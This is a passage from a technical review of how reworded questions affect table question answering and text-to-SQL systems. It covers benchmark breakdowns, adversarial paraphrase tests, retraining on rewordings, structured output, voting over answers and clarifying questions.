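SQLova kept SUM for "How many wins in the years after 1999?" and switched to COUNT for a question that contained the word "sum". The switch coincides with the phrase "later than", which should affect only the condition. Four sentences are too few to prove that this phrase caused it, especially since they also differ in other words, but they show that "how many" alone doesn't explain the error.

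Even before any rewording, SQLova was least accurate at choosing the operation. *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (2019), which introduced the system, reports that it chose the right operation for 90.6% of the WikiSQL test questions, the right output column for 96.8% and the right condition column for 94.3%. Part of the gap comes from wrong operation labels in WikiSQL. Training on such labels may also have led SQLova to confuse sums with counts.

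SAGE's wording may be ambiguous. Read literally, it treats each win as a separate item with its own year, so counting rows would be correct in a table with one row per win. Each row in this table is a season, so 2 is the number of seasons, not wins. The annotators could see the table when they judged the question, and most accepted it. SQLova had only the column names, so it had no information about what each row represented.

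SQLova's answer is therefore wrong, but the misreading is understandable. The other failure is harder to excuse, because "What is the sum of wins in the year later than 1999?" cannot be read as asking for a count. At most, it might mean the year 2000 alone, which would make the answer 5.

### Reworded questions, by type of query

*Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* has the most detailed breakdown of rewording results. It divides the Spider questions by the parts of SQL that their reference queries contain. ORDER BY sorts rows, and queries often use it to find the largest or smallest. GROUP BY calculates a count, sum or average for each group, HAVING filters those groups, and a nested query has another query inside it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 10.2 points overall:

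| Query contains | Questions | Original | Paraphrased | Drop | Drop for all other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORDER BY | 222 | 74.8% | 46.8% | 27.9 | 5.2 |
| GROUP BY | 265 | 62.3% | 47.6% | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Nested query | 152 | 67.8% | 55.1% | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| HAVING | 76 | 55.3% | 50.5% | 4.8 | 10.8 |

ORDER BY stands out because questions with and without it started from similar accuracy (74.8% and 77.8%), but those with it lost 22.7 points more. Combining the published error ranges gives an uncertainty of about 9 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The uncertainty is about as large for GROUP BY, but the extra loss there is only 5.9 points, which could be due to chance.

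The ORDER BY result did not hold on the other datasets. On BIRD, accuracy on the 194 questions with ORDER BY rose slightly after paraphrasing, from 35.6% to 37.3%. On FIBEN, a financial dataset, it rose from 26% to 60%, though with only 23 questions. If rewording generally made superlatives hard to understand, accuracy should have fallen on these datasets too.

Faulty paraphrases may account for some of the loss on Spider. One paraphrase of the question about the oldest car's maker uses the plural "Which car manufacturers", which could be read as a request for every maker with a model from the earliest year. A paraphrase can also leave out the requested sort order. Either change would hurt questions whose SQL uses ORDER BY more than others.

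The breakdown also can't separate superlatives from counting. "Which grade has the most students?" usually needs GROUP BY to count the students and ORDER BY to rank the grades, so it appears in both rows. It doesn't compare lookup with simple aggregation either. "How many wins did the team have in 1998?" and "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" need none of the four SQL features, so both would count as "other questions" in every row.

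Fragility didn't rise steadily with the number of joins, which combine tables, either. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 6.6 points on questions with no join, 16.4 with one and 6.7 with two. With three joins it fell from 80% to 12%, but there were only ten such questions.

Dr.Spider divides its rewordings by the kind of word replaced, not by the kind of question. Chang and colleagues ran seven fine-tuned text-to-SQL systems on them, and all seven show the same order:

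| Words replaced by synonyms | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Operation words | 6.3 | 16.2 |
| Column words | 12.6 | 21.2 |
| Value words | 19.5 | 43.7 |

Every system lost the fewest points when operation words were replaced and the most when value words were replaced. Lookup questions are still vulnerable to the two more damaging kinds of replacement, those of column words and value words. "How many wins did the team have in 1998?" needs no calculation, but the system still has to match a column and a value. The operation category combines sorting, comparison and aggregation words, so the result doesn't show which of those is the most fragile.

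Chang and colleagues tested comparisons and sorting separately, but their edits changed the question's meaning. For example, they replaced "more than" with "at least" and updated the reference query. PICARD scored 68.0% before and after the comparison changes and fell from 79.2% to 74.5% when the sort order was reversed. Changing a number that isn't stored in the database lowered its score by 6.1 points. It interpreted "3 youngest winners" correctly but treated "8 youngest winners" as winners aged 8. These tests measure whether a system responds correctly to a real change in meaning, so their results shouldn't be ranked with those for rewordings that preserve meaning.

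### Changed tables, unchanged questions

Other studies divide questions by the reasoning they need but change only the table. FREB-TQA, by Zhou and colleagues, separates extraction questions, which a single cell answers, from reasoning questions, which require combining or comparing cells. It sorted the questions from WikiTableQuestions using a set of rules and a language model. In a manual check, 94% of the extraction labels and 83% of the reasoning labels were correct.

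Swapping a table's rows and columns lowered TAPEX's accuracy on extraction questions from 79.8% to 24.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 71.8% to 54.5%. Moving the answer's row further down the table also lowered most systems' accuracy. But Zhou and colleagues applied these changes only to extraction questions and used different ones for reasoning questions, so the benchmark doesn't show which kind of question is more robust to changes.

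One test does compare two kinds of reasoning question. Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows to random positions and measured how many answers changed between right and wrong, in either direction, as a share of all questions. A system that picks a row by its position instead of finding the maximum should change its answer more often on questions with words such as "least":

| System | Comparison questions | Other reasoning questions | Gap |
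|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 11.0% | 4.0% | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.1% | 12.9% | 4.2 |
| OmniTab | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 |
| TAPEX | 10.2% | 9.7% | 0.5 |
| Binder (writes queries with GPT-3.5) | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 16.4% | 0.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that all six systems use position shortcuts, since every gap is above zero. The evidence is good for TAPAS and fair for Llama 2. The other four gaps are too small to distinguish from chance, because with at most 1,562 questions the sampling error is around 3 points.

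Much of the difficulty of a reasoning question can come from finding the relevant cells. When Zhou and colleagues cut the tables down to the part needed for the calculation, GPT-3.5's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose from 38.9% to 51.7%. TAPEX gained only half a percentage point, so the effect varies between systems.

Wolff and Hulsebos measured language models on finer categories, using tables of different lengths. They did not reword the questions. These are GPT-4o mini's accuracies, with table length in tokens:

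| Question type | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 41.6% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 64.0% |
| Largest or smallest | 36.2% | 47.2% | 44.6% | 35.9% |
| Count | 70.6% | 57.1% | 49.8% | 32.2% |
| Sum | 54.5% | 37.8% | 35.9% | 14.8% |
| Average | 48.5% | 39.9% | 32.8% | 15.2% |

No order of difficulty holds for every table size. On the shortest tables, all five models in the study did better at counting than at lookup, but on longer tables, lookup was the easiest question type for GPT-4o mini. Short tables make counting easier because there are fewer rows to miss. They should make lookup easier too, yet all five models did worse on lookup at 1,000 tokens than at 2,000, so the shortest lookup examples may have a flaw, such as missing rows.

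Wolff and Hulsebos also shuffled the columns for two of the models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 4 points on lookup, 11 on sums and 8 on averages, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 8, 2 and 4. The largest drop was on sums for Llama and on lookup for Qwen. But the lookup accuracies before shuffling (50% and 42%) don't match the study's full results for tables of that size (76% and 66%), so the lookup figures are doubtful.

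### Why raw drops mislead

Models are less accurate on harder questions even before any rewording. In *Same Content, Different Representations*, GPT-4o answered 72.6% of lookup questions correctly but only 36.2% of compositional ones, which take several steps. The gap was smaller for a language model that wrote SQL (67.1% and 57.3%), probably because the database did the calculation. Text-to-SQL accuracy still drops sharply when the queries themselves get harder. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), GPT-5 scored 90% on the easiest questions and 58% on the hardest.

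Because of these different starting points, the type of question that rewording hurts most can depend on how the loss is measured. Suppose that rewording lowers a system's accuracy from 73% to 66% on lookup and from 36% to 30% on compositional questions. Lookup loses more points (7 against 6), but compositional questions lose a larger share of their correct answers (17% against 10%). Robustness accuracy is a fairer measure than a drop in points, but *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* doesn't report it for each type of query.

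Harder questions also tend to need more decisions. To answer "Who coached in 2001?", a system has to find a row and a column. For "Who coached the season with the most wins?", it has to choose the column to rank by, the direction, the number of rows to keep and the column to print. Assume that each decision survives a rewording with probability 0.97, independently of the others:

- two decisions: 0.97² = 94% of answers survive
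- four decisions: 0.97⁴ = 89% of answers survive

The flip rate nearly doubles, from 6% to 11%, although no single decision is more likely to flip. Real decisions are not fully independent. Multiplying the accuracies of SQLova's six decisions gives 76%, but Zhu and colleagues put the share of completely correct queries at over 80% for the best WikiSQL systems, including SQLova, so its mistakes must cluster in the same questions.

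Extra decisions can't easily explain the ORDER BY result. After paraphrasing, accuracy on those questions was 63% of its original level, compared with 93% for the other Spider questions. At 0.97 per decision, the ORDER BY questions would need to involve about 15 decisions each, and the others about 2. Something else about the ORDER BY questions or their paraphrases must have lowered accuracy further.

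Some operations can give the right answer even when the system reads the wrong column. If a rewording makes a system choose Losses instead of Wins, the sum after 1999 changes from 12 to 8, but the count stays at 2 because both columns have the same number of filled cells. Counting can therefore look more robust than summing even when the system misreads the column just as often. *TableRouter* (2026) points out that a correct calculation over the wrong rows or column still doesn't answer the question. It found that giving a model computed results helped it with counting questions (47.1% correct, against 25.4% for a method without them) but put it 20.4 points behind on averages.

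Models can also get the right answer by guessing. When Zhou and colleagues removed the relevant information from financial tables, TAPEX and OmniTab still got some questions right, and the answer to each was "2019". A model that guesses between two years will often still be right after the question is reworded, but it will almost never guess a total correctly.

### Counts and ties with two right answers

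Counting and superlative questions can also have two good answers, only one of which is the reference answer. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) examined 664 BIRD questions whose wording leaves open how to calculate the answer. For 156 of them, another valid-looking interpretation changed the result. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. BIRD's reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, but counting each account once gives 55.

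Ties cause a similar problem. BIRD gives one answer to "Who is the tallest superhero?", but two heroes share the greatest height. Averages can also be ambiguous. If one film costs $6 to rent for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average price per day is $2.00 when each film counts equally, but $1.50 when the average price is divided by the average rental length.

Xu and colleagues tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two versions of GPT-6 (Sol and Luna) on 79 BIRD questions, each with two interpretations that two of the authors had confirmed were valid. The models scored 25% against BIRD's references and 57% when either interpretation counted as correct. A rewording that moves a model from one interpretation to the other would count as a flip, even though both answers are defensible. This makes counts and superlatives look more fragile than they are. Lookups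 can also be ambiguous, since "schools in Riverside" could refer to a district, a city or a county.

When the wording makes clear which of two answers is meant, current models usually give that answer. Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of requests, each with one open version that allowed either answer and two specific versions that differed only in the phrase specifying which one was meant. The models answered the specific versions correctly in 80–98% of the sets. For the open version, they often gave one answer without mentioning the other, even when they could compute both. They did worst on ties, where no model gave both answers in more than one of the 22 sets.

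A fuller description helped even more on ordinary benchmark questions. On 100 BIRD questions, the four models scored 49–74% with the original wording and 96–100% with an exact description of the reference query. The description changes more than the wording because it adds information, but the result shows that these models can carry out nearly all the required operations. Most of their errors on BIRD came from information missing from the question or from the form of the expected answer.

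### How far the evidence supports a ranking

The ranking by type of word replaced is better supported than any ranking by type of question. In all seven systems tested on Dr.Spider, replacing value words hurt performance most, followed by column words and then operation words. Those systems were trained on Spider's wording, and newer language models may not show the same order.

Questions that involve superlatives or sorting may be the most fragile, but the evidence comes only from Spider, with one model and paraphrases of uncertain quality. Grouped counts, sums and averages may come next, although their extra loss is within sampling error. No published result here ranks simple lookup, counting, summing and averaging by how well they survive rewording. SQLova's switch from 12 to 2 shows that a sum can fail, but it doesn't show that sums fail more often than lookups.

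A direct test would use matched questions about one column, such as the wins in 1998, the highest number of wins, the number of seasons with more than five wins, and the total. It would apply the same types of rewording to each question, repeat the original wording for comparison, and measure robustness accuracy for each kind of question.

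## Training and design changes that reduce the fragility

Developers can make a table QA system less fragile by changing its training or the way it produces an answer. Cho and colleagues marked the cells that each answer came from in the training data. Adversarial training is more common. Developers reword the training questions, keep the original answers, and retrain the system on both the original and reworded questions. For example, training on "How many wins have a year later than 1999?" paired with `SELECT SUM(Wins) WHERE Year > 1999` penalises the system for choosing COUNT instead of SUM.

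The method works only if the rewordings preserve the question's meaning. If the generator changes "after 1999" to "since 1999" but keeps the old answer, 12, the system learns to ignore the difference between the two words. Its flip rate then falls only because it has become more overstable.

### Retraining on SAGE's questions

Zhu and colleagues tried adversarial training on a smaller version of SQLova. They added about 56,000 rewordings of WikiSQL training questions, produced by their question generator SAGE, to the training set. Answer accuracy on the original test questions rose from 84.5% to 85.5%. The share of generated SQL queries that matched the reference query rose only from 79.0% to 79.4%, so most of the gain came from queries that differ from the reference. These queries may be correct but written differently, or they may return the right answer by luck.

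They then attacked the retrained system. The table gives the query flip rate and then the answer flip rate, both as shares of all generated questions:

| Attack | Before retraining | Retrained on rewordings aimed at the small SQLova | Retrained on rewordings aimed at the large SQLova |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 16.55% / 12.31% | 10.30% / 8.09% | 14.21% / 12.19% |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.36% / 21.85% | 25.29% / 19.83% | 25.57% / 20.51% |
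| Unconstrained | 53.97% / 46.07% | 53.46% / 45.15% | 51.01% / 43.26% |

Training on rewordings aimed at the small SQLova model removed 38% of the query flips under SAGE, but the protection transferred poorly to other attacks, removing only 8% of flips under nearest-neighbour edits and 1% under unconstrained edits. Training on "later than" teaches the system what that phrase means, but little about a stray word such as "downs".

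The unconstrained attack is a poor test of transfer, though, because annotators rejected most of its questions, and a system need not keep the old query when the question no longer makes sense. Nearest-neighbour edits are a fairer test because annotators accepted most of them. Most of the flips they caused also remained.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on SAGE's questions improves robustness regardless of which system the questions targeted. Training the small SQLova on questions that targeted the large one gave it some protection against both single-word attacks, but hardly changed its answer flip rate under SAGE itself (12.31% before, 12.19% after).

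It is also unclear why retraining helped. Zhu and colleagues did not compare SAGE's questions with 56,000 ordinary paraphrases, which might have worked as well. Many of SAGE's training questions may be invalid. If the rate is the same as in the human check of its test questions (21.3%), about 12,000 of them teach the system to keep a query that no longer matches the question. Flips may then have dropped partly because the system ignores real changes in meaning, but Zhu and colleagues did not test for this. They do not say whether they retrained SAGE against the new system, and an attacker who did so might find new weaknesses.

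### Training paraphrases from a language model

Zhao and colleagues had a language model write the training questions for their method, LETA (LLM-Enhanced Table QA Augmentation). For each kind of paraphrase, they gave GPT-3 five to eight worked examples that explained which words to change. They also generated altered tables, and trained TAPAS and TAPEX on the original and new examples together. Their baseline used rules to alter the tables and a program called BERT-Attack to replace words in the questions. These are the accuracies on WikiTableQuestions:

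| Model and test questions | Ordinary training | Rule-based baseline | LETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, word-level paraphrases | 38.6% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| TAPAS, sentence-level paraphrases | 41.1% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| TAPAS, original development set | 48.3% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| TAPEX, word-level paraphrases | 49.2% | 51.0% | 52.4% |
| TAPEX, sentence-level paraphrases | 49.5% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| TAPEX, original development set | 57.3% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

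LETA improved accuracy on paraphrases more than the baseline did and reduced it less on the original questions. TAPAS gained 4.5 points on word-level paraphrases and lost 1.8 on the development set, so LETA raises its overall accuracy only if more than 29% of users' questions resemble RobuT's word-level paraphrases. For TAPEX, the threshold is 38%. The share among ordinary users' questions may be below both thresholds, because RobuT's annotators were looking for wordings that fool a model. The altered tables in the training data may also account for part of the gains and losses.

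Zhao and colleagues estimate that 100 paraphrases cost about $1.50 with LETA, which uses GPT-3, and $80 with people. At those rates, one paraphrase for each of the 11,321 training questions would cost about $170 instead of $9,100. Evaluators rated 90% of LETA's word-level paraphrases and 92% of its sentence-level ones 4 or 5, slightly lower shares than for the human paraphrases.

Besides putting a question about the 1900s in the wrong century, GPT-3 left out some information and added details that weren't in the original questions. One paraphrase asked for the names of companies but left out the request for their stock codes. Another changed a song with "Hey" in its name to "Hey Ya!", a title that wasn't in the original question. In both cases, the old answer no longer fits the new question. GPT-3 also made a harmless mistake when it changed "players" to "athletes" instead of making the change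 to "How many" that the prompt called for.

LETA also had an advantage on this test because Zhao and colleagues chose its paraphrase categories by analysing RobuT's own reworded questions, whereas BERT-Attack had no such guidance. One worked example changes "How many cities" to "what is the quantity of cities", the same change they use to explain why the benchmark is needed. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to handle known kinds of rewording with few resources, but weaker evidence that it will cope with new ones.

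### Filling in a form before writing SQL

A developer can also leave the model as it is and change how it answers. *SQLStructEval* tested a pipeline in which the model fills in a form in JSON and a program compiles the form into SQL. For the running example, a simplified form would be:

```
{"select": {"operation": "SUM", "column": "Wins"},
 "where": {"column": "Year", "comparison": ">", "value": 1999}}
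```

The form makes the model state the operation, the column and the condition separately, so a person or program can inspect each one. The compiler does not correct these entries, so if the model misreads the question and enters COUNT, the query will return a count.

With GPT-5-mini on Spider, the pipeline's execution accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 74.2% when the model wrote SQL directly and 73.6% for DIN-SQL, which splits the task into several prompts. Agreement, the share of correct queries that have the most common structure, rose from 55.2% to 63.2%. Part of that rise comes from the scoring. A question with no correct query scores zero, so agreement goes up when the model answers more questions correctly, even if its queries are no more consistent.

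Filling in the form probably helped the model make better decisions, since about 82% of the compiled queries that ran were correct. The pipeline did not gain accuracy by avoiding invalid SQL. About 4% of its attempts failed to run, whereas nearly all of GPT-5-mini's direct queries ran.

The main drawback is that the pipeline requires a compiler that supports every kind of query users need. In this test, 2.9% of attempts did not compile. *SQLStructEval* tested the pipeline on repeated runs of the same question, not on paraphrases, so the pipeline's effect on flips is unknown. When wrong queries are included, the pipeline produced more distinct structures per question than direct SQL did (2.5 against 1.9), so it did not make the model's output more uniform overall.

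### Running code and searching the database

Running code protects the calculation that follows the three decisions, but not the decisions themselves. In *Same Content, Different Representations*, writing SQL helped with multi-step questions, but the experiment didn't reword the questions, so it didn't measure whether rewording flips the answer.

Access to the database can also help a model keep the query's condition correct when a question is reworded. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 to use three tools before answering. One runs a draft query, another summarises what a column contains, and the third searches the stored values. If the user types "US" and the cells contain "USA", the search can find the stored spelling. This could prevent many failures, since value synonyms were the most damaging replacements in Dr.Spider.

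These tools help less with choosing the right operation or column. A query with a misspelled value usually returns no rows, which gives the model a reason to check the query. But a query that counts seasons instead of adding up wins returns 2, and nothing about that result suggests a mistake.

The trained model answered 74.3% of BIRD's development questions correctly, using up to eight turns for each. Those questions had their original wording, so the score doesn't measure how often the tools prevent rewording from changing the answer.

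### Voting over several wordings

A system can also generate its own rewordings of a question, answer every version and return the most common answer. The running example and the four rewordings of it that most of Zhu and colleagues' annotators accepted give five versions. SQLova's queries return 12 for the three that say "after 1999" and 2 for the two that say "later than 1999", so a vote would return 12. If one more version said "later than" instead of "after", the vote would return 2.

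Voting across wordings can protect all three decisions, but only against mistakes that vary with the wording. If each of five wordings has an independent 80% chance of a correct answer, and all the wrong answers agree, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the system usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong.

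There seems to be no published test of voting over rewordings in table QA. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, at least one of ten paraphrases gave the right answer for 84.6% of the Spider questions. A vote over those paraphrases can't score higher than that, and it will score lower if a wrong answer is more common than the right one for any of those questions. The paraphrases also came from the correct query, which a working system doesn't have. Dave and colleagues don't consider repeated attempts a practical substitute for getting the answer right the first time.

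*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025), the closest direct test, used logic and arithmetic puzzles to compare voting over paraphrases with retraining on puzzles that had shuffled sentences and irrelevant facts. Voting raised accuracy when the facts came in random or reverse order, but lowered it when they came in the order needed for the solution. The retrained model did well with all three orders. Yao and colleagues left training on paraphrases to future work.

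More evidence exists for voting over repeated answers to a single wording. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, had models write 16 queries per question, ran them all and took the most common result. They tested both Spider and Spider-Syn, the version with synonyms, so the gap between the two scores can be compared with and without voting:

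| Model | Spider: one answer / vote | Spider-Syn: one answer / vote | Gap: one answer / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, SQL only | 81.6% / 82.5% | 73.8% / 75.2% | 7.8 / 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQL only | 79.8% / 81.8% | 71.5% / 73.7% | 8.3 / 8.1 |
| CodeS 7B, SQL only | 79.3% / 80.9% | 69.1% / 71.1% | 10.2 / 9.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, with reasoning | 82.1% / 83.8% | 71.7% / 76.8% | 10.4 / 7.0 |
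| Qwen2.5 7B, with reasoning | 80.5% / 82.6% | 71.2% / 76.2% | 9.3 / 6.4 |
| CodeS 7B, with reasoning | 80.0% / 82.3% | 69.1% / 71.4% | 10.9 / 10.9 |

Voting over one wording raised every score but did little to narrow the gap between scores with the original wording and scores with synonyms. For the models that wrote only SQL, the gap hardly changed. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, it narrowed by about 3 points for two of the three.

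Voting also takes 16 times as much compute, and the benefit can be very small. For Kakkar and colleagues' best model, it added 0.45 points on BIRD, or about seven of 1,534 questions.

Another option is to vary the table's format. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, gave models each table in four formats and took the most common answer. For the four models tested on the same 2,000 WikiTableQuestions examples, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 8.6 points. The single-answer prompt also asked the models to state their confidence, which may explain some of the difference. On TableBench, a harder dataset, no model gained more than 1.3 points.

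Voss prefers formats to paraphrases because a new format keeps all of the table's content, while paraphrasing can introduce errors. But changing the format doesn't change the question's wording. If a model reads "later than" as a request for a count in all four formats, it will still answer 2.

Voting can also lower accuracy. *Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), which tested models on images of tables, reports that voting reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 73.0% to 53.3%. According to the paper, the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. That explains why voting can fail, but with a drop this large, the sampled answers were probably also worse than the single answer. *CSC-SQL* (2025) tries to avoid such failures by giving the two most popular queries to a second model, which writes a new one. This requires more computation and helps little when nearly all the queries agree.

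### Asking the user

When a question has two reasonable meanings, a vote can only choose the more common reading. A system can instead ask the user which meaning they intended. *ARCS* (2026) describes a system that finds the ambiguous phrases in a question and offers the user multiple-choice answers, with sliders for numbers. Choosing between "total wins" and "number of seasons" is easier than explaining a question from scratch.

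Each question takes up the user's time, so a system should ask the most useful one first. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) chooses the question that is expected to remove the most uncertainty:

information gain = H(before) − Σₐ p(a) · H(after answer a)

A system can choose which clarifying question to ask by estimating how much the user's answer would reduce the entropy of the possible queries. Suppose a user asks "How many wins from 1999?" and the system considers it equally likely that the user means 1999 alone or every season from 1999 on, but is 90% sure that the user wants a total and not a count. If the two uncertainties are independent, asking about the seasons removes 1 bit of uncertainty and asking about the operation removes 0.47 bits, so the system should ask about the seasons.

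A system can protect any of the three decisions by asking the user a clarifying question, provided it asks about the right decision. The benefit could be large, because the current models that Xu and colleagues tested usually answered correctly once the wording specified which of two answers was meant. Accuracy would probably be lower in a real conversation, because the system first has to notice the ambiguity.

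*Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) trains a model to choose between returning a query and requesting clarification. Asking an ordinary model how sure it is works poorly. Voss found that GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 99.5% on WikiTableQuestions but answered only 76.2% of the questions correctly.

Disagreement between answers is a better warning. In Voss's experiment, accuracy was above 85% when all four table formats gave the same answer and below 40% when fewer than three agreed. *DeepEye-SQL* reports a correlation of 0.954 between a query's share of the votes and its accuracy on BIRD, and the system runs its extra checks only on queries with a low share. A table QA system could also use split votes to decide when to ask the user what they meant. After SQLova's three-to-two split, it would ask whether the user wants the total number of wins or the number of seasons.
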